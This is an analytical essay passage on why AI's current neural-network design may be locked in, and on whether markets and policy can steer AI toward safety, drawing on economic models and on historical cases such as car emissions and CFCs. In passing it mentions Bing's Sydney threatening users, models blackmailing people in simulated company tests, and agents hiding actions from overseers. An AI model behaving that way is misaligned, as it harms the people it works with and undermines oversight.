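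Shared benchmarks attract money to the present design because they let investors and buyers see improvement. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's models gained 16 points on it between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. A design whose main merit was that people could inspect its reasoning might gain nothing on such an index. This is probably the weakest source of lock-in, though, because benchmarks such as ARC-AGI soon become too easy and researchers have to replace them.

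### AI that helps to build AI

Developers increasingly use their models to write code, run experiments and suggest improvements to the next model. More capable AI makes research more productive, which leads to better algorithms, and those make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would produce "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up without any growth in staff or chips.

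Each link in this loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates if the product of these elasticities exceeds one. If the product is less than one, progress slows unless someone adds people or chips.

One link is set at 1, on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year. Another is set at about 6.5, based on an estimate that a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 percent on a scale derived from the Epoch index. The remaining link must then exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

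The best available figure is well below that. In early 2025, studies had found no clear productivity gain for engineers using AI. In 2026, after the index had risen 16 points, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a survey of technical workers by the research organisation METR, would give about 4 percent per point.

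One calculation, presented as very rough, suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger. OpenAI, for instance, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation devoted to coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months. Even if the feedback became strong enough, shortages of chips or data could hold progress back.

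Lock-in requires much less than self-sustaining acceleration. Feedback too weak for that still improves the present design faster than people could alone. It may also favour that design over its rivals, because Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are quick to check, such as in making an existing model run faster. They expect it to help less with new architectures, which take longer to test. If they are right, the growing use of AI in research will widen the present design's lead, even if researchers working on its rivals have the same tools.

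Researchers can use today's AI models to develop alternatives to the dominant design as well as to improve it. An AI system that writes good code for graphics processors could save the designers of a new architecture like Mamba much of the work of making it run efficiently. The effect on lock-in therefore depends partly on who has access to the models. If a developer keeps its best model to itself, it gives its own design an advantage, because rivals can't buy access.

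### What another design could reuse

The cost of leaving the present design depends on how much of this investment could be reused. Land, power connections and cooling systems can serve almost any kind of computing. Accelerators suit anything that consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which includes LeCun's programme and most other proposals for trained networks. Accelerators would be less useful for a system that searches through logical rules one step at a time.

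Trained weights transfer badly to a different kind of network, and Solar Open 2 could reuse few of them. Data transfers much better, because a language model can produce practice problems, worked solutions and records of agents at work that another kind of network can train on. Engineers who know how to run tens of thousands of chips without constant breakdowns would be valuable to any large project, but their sense of which experiments are worth trying applies mostly to the networks they have worked on.

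Premise 2 is therefore weak when applied to a rival design that would use the same chips and learn from the same data, and weaker still for a partial change like the new form of attention in Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is much stronger for a design whose rules people could read, because that design could reuse the buildings but little of the software or experience. Unfortunately for safety, the replacements that are easiest to adopt are those most like the present design, and they may be just as hard for an overseer to understand.

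Society's dependence on AI is separate from its dependence on a particular design. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) distinguishes lock-in in a technology's development from lock-in in its use. People could hardly give up electricity now, but they can still change how they generate it. Similarly, a hospital might become unable to work without AI, yet not need any particular kind of neural network.

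### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma that lock-in makes hard to escape. By the time people know what harm a technology does, the economy has adapted to it, and a change that was once easy has become slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. The commissioners could easily have changed how the car developed if they had known what to change.

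In Arthur's model, waiting makes a trailing design much more expensive to rescue: the rescue cost 150 when the leader was ahead by 50, and 12,500 when it was ahead by 500. AI's trained networks fit this pattern well. Developers settled on them by about 2015, when the best systems labelled photographs and translated text, and nobody could yet have tested whether an AI agent would hide its actions from its overseers. A government could have funded other approaches cheaply then, but it would have had little idea which dangers to guard against. It now has safety tests and reports of real incidents to guide it, but any rival it funds has to compete with developers who have promised more than a trillion dollars for computing power.

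Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could correct cheaply, and to keep alternatives available, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Arthur likewise suggests that a government could pay for the exploration of promising but unpopular technologies, though officials would have to guess which ones were promising.

The dilemma is milder for the parts of AI that developers revise with every release, such as rewards and agents' permissions, because a government can wait for evidence without losing much. But the trained network itself gets harder to replace the longer a government waits, as long as use keeps improving it faster than its rivals.

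## Whether the market rewards safer AI

Even if developers never replace the trained network, they still choose which improvements to make to it. Premise 3 of the pessimistic argument is that they choose on economic grounds, and so improve safety only where they or their buyers gain from it.

### Private and external safety

Part of the benefit of safety is private, meaning that it goes to the developer and its customers. An agent that follows instructions and doesn't delete files by mistake is easier to sell, and a developer whose product injures someone may lose a lawsuit. The rest of the benefit is external and goes to people outside the sale, such as the potential victims of an attack planned with a model's help.

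Suppose an amount of safety *s* costs a developer *C*(*s*), earns the developer *B*(*s*), and is worth *E*(*s*) to everyone else. The developer adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it earns, when *B*′(*s*) = *C*′(*s*). The best amount for society as a whole is where *B*′(*s*) + *E*′(*s*) = *C*′(*s*).

For example, suppose each unit of safety is worth $4 million to the developer and $16 million to outsiders, and another unit costs $2 million times the number already bought. The developer stops at two units, where the next one would cost $4 million. Society would want ten, because each unit is worth $20 million in total. The developer buys too little because it ignores benefits that nobody pays it for, which can happen even if it is neither reckless nor mistaken.

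### A model of the race

Competition can widen the gap, because a developer that makes its AI safer may lose its lead as well as money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with all values equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

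A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams choose the same safety level *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small ε raises that chance by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by ε*se*/µ. But it makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The two effects balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

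When µ and enmity (*e*) are both 1, each team in a two-team race chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose total safety, and the risk with five drops to 60 percent.

Teams are more dangerous when they know more about capabilities. If each team knows its own capability, the risk at the original values rises to 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. The risk is the same if every team knows everyone's capability, but for a different reason. The leading team then sets its safety at Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead. This is the most caution it can take without giving the runner-up a reason to cut corners and overtake it, so it can be completely safe only if it is far ahead.

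Extra teams usually increase the danger. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety (a high µ). Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions that the first team to finish takes everything and that every bit of safety slows a team down. The model also has no customers, so nobody can earn anything by being safe. Losing has so far been less final in frontier AI, where several developers make money at once and one that falls behind can release a new system a few months later. The model is too optimistic, however, in assuming that a disaster costs the winning team everything it was racing for, since a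 real developer might lose far less than its victims do.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between them. They think people can do little about µ, which determines how much advantage risk-taking brings and depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest favouring lines of research where that advantage is small. This is an argument for changing the direction of AI as well as its rate. If developers adopted a design whose safety measures barely reduced capability, the race would become less dangerous even if they trusted each other no more than before.

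### Safety that sells

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best example of a safety technique that the market adopted. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people to choose between two short clips of its movements. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that nobody could easily write down. OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3. In results published in 2022, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT followed that November, and human feedback soon became a standard part of post-training.

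No law required developers to adopt the technique. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that it makes models more helpful and less likely to offend people, both of which benefit developers. But companies have adopted only part of the original project. Raters can't reliably judge work they don't understand, and they will understand less of what models produce as the models improve. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. Debate isn't ready to improve any product, and Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on forms of feedback that will benefit them sooner.

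Businesses that let agents act in their own systems also have good reason to pay for dependable ones. Microsoft learned the value of dependability in 2023, when its Bing chatbot adopted a persona called Sydney and threatened users. Delaney and colleagues think that robustness, meaning acceptable performance on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, will be key to selling AI for high-stakes work, even where it lowers peak performance. This judgement about incentives doesn't show how much extra buyers will pay, but it is hard to see why a bank would want an unpredictable agent.

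Customers can only reward the reliability they notice. A firm that tries an agent on a thousand tasks will notice if the agent fails at fifty of them. But it will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in ten million tasks, even though that may be the failure that matters to people outside the firm.

### What the companies research

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback and ten about robustness. Only two were about safety by design, which looks for alternatives to deep learning that might be fundamentally safer, such as systems with a mathematical proof that their risk is below some limit. No paper was mainly about the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another.

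Weak incentives could explain these gaps. A system that developers can prove safe would probably be less capable at first. When several companies' systems cause harm together, it is hard to know whom to blame, so no company's reputation is clearly at stake. Research on restraining AI systems from seeking power accounted for three papers. It has a worse problem, because the restraint may remove the persistence in pursuing a goal that makes an agent worth buying.

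Another possible explanation for the lack of work on safety by design is that researchers doubt it will succeed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has no AI product to sell, yet it moved away from one such approach because it no longer expected significant results in time. At Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they focus on safety measures that developers can easily add to the way they already train models. They accept that other approaches might offer stronger guarantees.

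The review also contains evidence against a purely commercial explanation. Nineteen papers were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate a network's weights into concepts that people understand, and Anthropic produced most of them. Customers hardly notice this work. It may help the company recruit researchers, or its leaders may simply care about it.

Paper counts measure effort only crudely, because companies keep some safety research secret and a paper may represent one person's month or a large team's year. Incentives also predicted later research imperfectly. Delaney and colleagues found one paper on deliberately building models that misbehave so that researchers can study them, and did not expect companies' incentives to do this work to grow much. Anthropic has since published several studies of misbehaving models, including one in 2025 in which models from various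 developers tried to blackmail people in simulated companies.

### How much capability safety costs

How safe a developer makes its models also depends on what it must give up to do so, often called the alignment tax or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning and counts a tax only if the score falls.

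Making a model safer can weaken its other abilities, and the size of the loss can vary a lot between models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested a way to adjust how strongly two small models followed a reward for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Raising the setting from 0 to 2 made both models more truthful, a Llama model by about seven points and a Qwen model by about five. But the Llama model's score on school mathematics fell from 57.0 to 54.7, while the Qwen model's fell from 82.2 to 65.5, a drop about seven times as large.

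*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss of general ability. It cites an experiment in which a reasoning model lost more of that ability when trained on the more effective of two safety datasets. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, concludes that the evidence doesn't justify assuming the loss is unavoidable. This seems the better reading, because researchers keep finding ways to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, such as leaving the weights that matter most for reasoning unchanged during safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to the ordinary pretraining data had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It predicts that developers will prefer such techniques,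 which are simple to add and reduce performance only slightly.

Most research on the cost of safety is about teaching models to refuse harmful requests. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), for instance, describes a way to estimate that cost by disabling the refusal mechanism in four open models and comparing them with the originals. Such tests leave out the costs of monitoring agents, guarding a model's weights or postponing a release, which could easily be larger.

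Developers rarely publish figures for the cost of their safeguards. In announcing its new safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the stricter safeguards it introduced in May 2025 had come at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company". These safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic warned that the next levels of protection might not be so affordable.

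Cheaper safety helps, but developers would still buy too little of it. If each unit in the earlier example cost half as much, the developer would buy four units instead of two, while the best amount for society would rise from ten to twenty.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

For over two years Anthropic seemed willing to sacrifice a great deal for other people's safety. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that the company would pause if it had to. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise. It lists the precautions Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do, and separately those Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but won't adopt alone.

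Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic also blames a political climate hostile to regulation and ambiguous tests, which often can't show whether a model has become dangerous enough to trigger stricter rules. It adds that a single company may be unable to meet the highest security standards. Futurism quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training.

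*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes a further problem with the old policy. Anthropic had a reason not to admit that it had crossed a danger threshold, because crossing one could force it to pause.

The old promise was also less firm than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that this exception covered cases where Anthropic would add little to a danger someone else had created, whereas the company may now cross a threshold first. He thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on and made future agreements between developers harder. He cites another critic, Oliver Habryka, who considers the old policy unworkable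 but recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that it was binding.

Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and that other companies will weaken their own policies. But on balance they prefer an honest statement to a promise the company wouldn't have kept, and they note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. They also make perhaps the most telling criticism, that a company that believes only collective action will work should campaign harder for regulation.

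Under the new policy, Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model in some circumstances, for example if it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. The leading team in the race model behaves similarly when everyone's capability is known, since it also trades some of its lead for safety. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances too, and developers paused some of their work later in the year.

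Anthropic and many of its critics therefore agree that a company in its position would not bear the cost of a long pause alone. This supports premise 3 in cases where safety is expensive and mostly benefits outsiders. But it is evidence only of what Anthropic expected, because the company said it had not yet faced the situation it was preparing for.

### Liability and insurance

A government could turn some of the external benefit of safety into a private one by making developers pay for the harm they cause. If the developer in the earlier example had to cover half of what outsiders lose, each unit of safety would be worth $12 million to it instead of $4 million, and it would buy six units.

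Legal liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. A developer worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, however good the courts are. A victim may also struggle to prove which of several AI systems caused the harm, or that the harm would not have happened anyway.

Liability can even discourage safety research. Delaney and colleagues point out that a court is more likely to find a company negligent if the company's own experiments had revealed the danger. Strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, would largely avoid this problem because the company gains nothing in court by staying ignorant. The European Union has moved toward strict liability with its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and lets people claim for injuries and damaged property without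 proving negligence. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. But the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

Insurers could give AI developers a financial reason to be careful before anyone gets hurt by charging riskier developers more. But they would have to estimate the risk without any record of AI catastrophes to work from. Insurers had the same difficulty with nuclear power. In 1957, American insurers would cover only about $60 million of the damage from a reactor accident, so Congress promised up to $500 million more and capped the industry's liability at the total. Investors could then afford to build reactors, but the public bore the risk of any damage above the cap.

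### Where the private reward runs out

The market already rewards agents that obey instructions, chatbots that don't embarrass their makers and protection against harms that lead to lawsuits. It rewards some other safety measures only up to a point. A developer wants to stop thieves from taking its model's weights because they are valuable. Stopping the best-equipped governments would cost far more, and much of the benefit would go to the people those governments might harm. Anthropic accordingly promises to maintain its present security whatever others do, but lists protection against most state attackers only as a recommendation for the industry.

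The criteria give developers little reason to look for fundamentally safer designs, to prevent harms that several companies' systems cause together, or to hold back a profitable model while rivals release theirs. The market may reward legible reasoning more, since it also helps developers find out why an agent failed.

Premise 3 is too strong if it covers everything developers do. Anthropic's interpretability work suggests that a company will do some safety research that customers hardly notice, at least while the research is cheap compared with the business as a whole. The premise is much more convincing for safety measures that would make a developer lose its lead. Companies would probably adopt those only if their competitors had to as well, and a law could require that of all of them at once.

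## How entrenched designs have been changed by policy

According to premise 4 of the pessimistic argument, a law that bound every AI developer would come too late, because nothing a society would agree to can change what is profitable or replace an entrenched design. If that holds for technology in general, we would expect to find no government that has redirected an entrenched design at a reasonable cost.

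### Six ways out of lock-in

Castaldi and Dosi mostly explain why societies get stuck with past choices, but they think lock-ins "seldom have an absolute nature" and list six forces that can end them. One is invasion, which may be literal but is often the arrival of a practice from elsewhere, such as the Japanese management methods that firms in other countries copied. People also never adapt completely to the roles their society gives them, and the gap between those roles and their private beliefs can lead to revolt. Behaviour that departs from the average can sometimes tip a whole group into a new pattern. Differences in skills, strategies and preferences keep minority options alive. An arrangement that has to satisfy several standards may break down when it falls too far short on one, as central planning did when formal hierarchies no longer matched who made the decisions. The last force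 is radical innovation, which can open a new technological paradigm.

Variety is probably the easiest of these for a government to create deliberately, since it can fund research on unpopular designs or buy a few systems of each kind. It can also require products to meet a standard, such as passing a safety test, so that the cheapest design may still fail. Copying a foreign regulation would count as a deliberate invasion. Governments can fund research that might lead to a new paradigm, but they can't schedule a breakthrough. Private disbelief and deviance are even harder to plan. A government can at most protect people who act on them, such as employees who report dangers at their own company.

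Funding an unpopular design would achieve little, however, if researchers went back to the popular one as soon as the money ran out.

### Why research follows the leader

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, work out when researchers would return to a technology they had left. In their model, the economy produces output from clean and dirty inputs, such as solar and coal power. Scientists work on improving machines in whichever sector they expect to bring them more profit, and each success makes a machine better by a fixed percentage.

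Improving an advanced machine pays better than improving a backward one, because the same percentage improvement is worth more. The sector that employs more workers also buys more machines. But the backward sector produces less, so its output sells at a higher price, which makes improving it more attractive.

If buyers regard clean and dirty power as almost interchangeable, the price of one can't rise far above the price of the other. Higher prices in the less advanced sector are then not enough to attract scientists, who work in the advanced sector instead. Their work extends its lead, which attracts more research. The scientists behave much like the adopters in Arthur's model, and if dirty technology starts far enough ahead, they never work on clean technology unless somebody intervenes.

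The size of the intervention depends on how far behind the clean technology is. If scientists in both sectors are equally likely to succeed, the reward for clean research relative to dirty research is about (*c*/*d*)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)), where *c* and *d* are the productivity of clean and dirty technology and α is the share of income that goes to machines. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily buyers switch between clean and dirty inputs. When ε is 3, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of dirty inputs reduces their use relative to clean inputs by about 3 percent.

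With ε at 3 and α at one third, the exponent is 2/3 × 2, or 4/3. If clean technology is half as advanced as dirty technology, clean research brings scientists 0.5^(4/3), or about 40 percent, of the reward of dirty research. A government therefore has to raise the returns to clean research about 2.5 times before scientists switch, or about 6.3 times if clean technology is a quarter as advanced. (The full condition in the paper allows for progress during the current period, which adds about 3 percent to both figures.) A tax on the profits from dirty research works equally well, and would have to take about 60 percent of them in the first case and 84 percent in the second.

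The support can be temporary because scientists keep working on clean technology without a subsidy once it is slightly ahead. While the support lasts, every scientist works on clean technology, and dirty technology stands still. At 2 percent a year, the growth rate in the paper's numerical example, clean technology needs about 35 years to close a twofold gap and 70 years to close a fourfold one.

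AI research moves much faster. If a safer design improved threefold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues assume for algorithmic efficiency, it could close a fourfold gap in about fifteen months. But it would catch up that quickly only if researchers everywhere stopped improving the leading design.

A research subsidy does not address the damage that dirty production causes in the meantime, so Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining it with a tax on dirty inputs. Without the subsidy, the tax would have to be much higher, starting at 40 times the level in one of their examples. Delay also reduces welfare, because the gap between clean and dirty technology keeps widening. With a high elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs and a very low discount rate, waiting ten years reduces welfare as much as losing 8.5 percent of consumption.

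Some evidence suggests that research responds to prices in this way. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, who found that air conditioners became cheaper while energy prices were stable, and became more efficient after oil prices rose. David Popp found a similar response in American patents for energy-saving technology between 1970 and 1994. These studies support the claim that prices influence what engineers work on, but they don't show that a temporary subsidy can help a lagging technology overtake the leader.

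The model also assumes that the government knows which technology is clean. *Distorted Innovation* (2023) acknowledges that governments have often failed to pick winners, and cites the science writer Matt Ridley's argument that official direction inevitably hampers step-by-step innovation. It takes an intermediate position, since markets can also get the direction of research wrong. Choosing the right technology is harder for AI than for energy, because solar power is plainly cleaner than coal, while researchers disagree about which AI designs would be safe.

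*Power Couple?* (2026) raises a different doubt by examining why fossil fuel dependence has lasted so long if policy can redirect innovation. Part of its answer is that clean power needs generating capacity as well as research. Companies' incentives to expand AI interact with governments' decisions about how much clean capacity to build, and under some conditions this interaction produces lock-in that neither intended.

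### If safer AI is not a substitute

The hopeful results depend on ε. When α is one third, a temporary subsidy can prevent an environmental disaster only if ε is at least 1.5 and the environment starts in good enough condition. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, the government has to intervene permanently, because better clean technology makes the economy richer and so increases demand for dirty inputs too. If ε is below 1, clean and dirty inputs are complements, so people need both. Scientists then work on the backward sector without a subsidy, but dirty production grows along with clean production, and only an end to economic growth can prevent the disaster.

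Nobody seems to know the equivalent figure for safer and less safe AI, and it probably varies by task. An agent that waits for a person's approval might replace one that acts independently in a bank that checks the work anyway, but it would be a poor substitute in a job that requires responding faster than people can.

Some safety technology is clearly a complement. An AI system that monitors other agents has no use without them, and a better monitor makes it worthwhile to use agents in more places. In the model, this wider use would increase the damage, because each unit of dirty input always does the same amount. But a monitor can reduce the damage per use, and the model has no way to represent this kind of steering within a design, only the replacement of one design with another.

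Pollution also differs from some AI risks in that it builds up from millions of sources, so moving most production to clean inputs solves most of the problem. In the model's examples, even if all research switches at once, clean inputs take about 30 years to reach 90 percent of all inputs when ε is 10, and over 100 years when ε is 3. For some AI risks, 90 percent might not be nearly enough, because a single dangerous system could cause a catastrophe.

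### Economists on steering AI

Economists who apply similar reasoning to AI have mostly studied how fast people should adopt it and what it will do to jobs. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a technology that improves faster than the one it replaces but may prove disastrous. Each sector decides when to switch, and some can't switch back after a disaster. Gradual adoption limits how many sectors could be stuck with the technology before society learns whether it is dangerous.

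In one numerical example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the chance to about 8 percent. The best policy spreads adoption over about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and over almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower for the faster-improving technology because the damage it could do grows with its abilities, and a delay matters less when its benefits will keep growing anyway.

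In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they ignore some of the harm to others. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a tax on use that varies by sector. If that is impractical, they suggest a "regulatory sandbox", which keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until people have more reason to trust it. Their results depend on society learning about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. If people learn mainly from experience, they learn less by waiting.

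The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many situations, liability after the fact works better than restrictions in advance. Liability is less helpful when the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) considers how to direct research for the sake of workers. A 2020 version gave the example of intelligent assistants that make people more productive. In the later version, steering at first becomes more valuable as technology reduces the value of labour. Past a critical point, the value of steering declines, and governments do better to redistribute income. A government that waits could therefore find that steering has become less beneficial, even if it still has full power to steer. The argument doesn't imply the same about catastrophic risks, whose prevention doesn't become less valuable as AI improves.

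The choice of policy instrument also matters. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells firms access to its AI model, and those firms bear some of the costs when the model is unsafe. Audits and fines increase the developer's spending on safety without using public money, but they reduce the profits from adopting AI and may slow its spread. Subsidies increase both safety and profits, at the taxpayer's expense. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies may treat a tax as the price of doing business, or even as a moral licence, and carry on as before, which is especially worrying if the harm is irreversible. It is harder for companies to pay and carry on under a legal limit on the product itself, which the United States chose for cars.

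### Car emissions in the United States

In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut the emissions of new cars by 90 percent within five years, and President Richard Nixon established the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). *Milestones*, an official chronology, lists limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile by 1975, and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile by 1976.

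No carmaker had the technology to meet these limits. Economists call such laws technology-forcing, and the American research organisation Equitable Growth (2016) considers this one probably the most famous in the country's history. Market demand alone would not have produced cars this clean. Johnson, in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, recounts that Phil Myers, president of the automotive engineers' society, supported the law because individual buyers would not choose to pay more for a cleaner car. His point about cars is much the same as premise 3 about AI.

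Congress allowed EPA to suspend the emissions limits for a year if carmakers could not meet them in time. To decide, the agency needed to know what was technically possible, and the companies had an interest in saying that little was. In *Establishing the State of the Art*, Vinsel describes how EPA carried out its own assessments and held hearings between 1972 and 1975. The agency started with very little information, partly because a 1969 settlement with the government, which had accused the carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, barred them from sharing research on emissions.

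EPA refused a suspension at first, then granted one in 1973 after a court told it to reconsider. Congress later allowed more time, and in 1977 it relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides to 1 gram per mile. Carmakers missed the original deadlines, but they fitted most new American cars with catalytic converters from the 1975 model year.

A catalytic converter passes exhaust over a coating of metals such as platinum, which help leftover fuel and carbon monoxide react with oxygen. Lead ruins this coating, so the government had to change the fuel as well as the car. According to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*, EPA began in 1974 by requiring unleaded petrol for new cars with converters. Chemical companies that specialised in catalysts, rather than carmakers, developed the core technology. These companies stood to gain from strict limits, so the government had a source of expertise whose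 interests differed from the carmakers'.

Later converters also removed nitrogen oxides, but only if the engine received almost exactly the right mixture of air and fuel. Carmakers added oxygen sensors and electronic controls to achieve this, and by 1981 most new American cars had such a system. Adding a converter to the exhaust pipe thus led engineers to change how the engine burned fuel. Honda had already met the 1975 limits without a converter by redesigning the combustion chamber. It could do so because Congress had limited emissions without prescribing how carmakers should meet the limits.

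EPRINC's *U.S. Motor Vehicle Pollution Reduction Progress since 1970* estimates that a 1968 Ford Mustang emitted between 1,500 pounds and a ton of the main regulated pollutants per 100,000 miles, while a 2016 Mustang emitted 10 to 20 pounds. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* puts the reduction in emissions for cars in general at 99 percent since 1970. Carmakers met the early limits by retuning engines, which wasted fuel and made cars run badly, but the catalytic converters they used later allowed good performance and fuel economy.

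This policy steered the technology within the existing design. Carmakers kept the petrol engine, but made it cleaner only because the law had changed which cars they could profitably sell. The converters did little about carbon dioxide, however. Smog comes largely from imperfect combustion, which engineers can correct, but petrol produces carbon dioxide even when it burns perfectly. Similarly, safeguards on a trained network might prevent many kinds of misuse without making its reasoning any easier to read.

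### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safer replacement for refrigerator coolants that could burn or poison people. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but refrigerators, air conditioners and foam makers still used CFCs.

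DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, knew of possible substitutes but stopped most of its research on them around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely and the substitutes would have cost customers more. In 1985, British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which originally required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont resumed its research and in 1988 promised to stop making the chemicals.

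Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol as the evidence of ozone damage and the substitutes for CFCs improved. Rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996, and poorer countries had until 2010, with a fund to help them pay for the change. The treaty also banned trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join, and eventually every country did.

EPA reports that, compared with 1990 predictions, the American phase-out of the most damaging ozone-depleting substances was four to six years faster, covered 13 more chemicals and cost 30 percent less. EPA also expects full implementation of the Montreal Protocol to prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 63 million cataracts in the United States, though these estimates cover people born over many decades.

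Together with the car standards, this refutes premise 4 as a general claim. But manufacturers replaced only part of the technology. They changed the coolant and adapted their compressors, and refrigerators still work on the same principle. Replacing an unsafe component with a less studied one can also create a new problem. Many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

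Cheating on the CFC ban was hard to hide because stations around the world measure the chemicals directly in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again.

### Electric cars

California's attempt to replace the petrol engine went badly at first. In 1990 the state's Air Resources Board required zero-emission cars to make up 2 percent of the largest carmakers' sales in the state by 1998 and 10 percent by 2003. In practice, only battery cars qualified. General Motors built about 1,100 of its EV1, a two-seater whose first version had lead-acid batteries and a range of less than 100 miles.

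The board dropped the early targets in 1996. Carmakers then sued over the 2003 target, and the board weakened it. General Motors took back its electric cars and crushed most of them. The order had created a demand for emission-free cars, but no carmaker could build one that many people wanted at a price that covered its cost.

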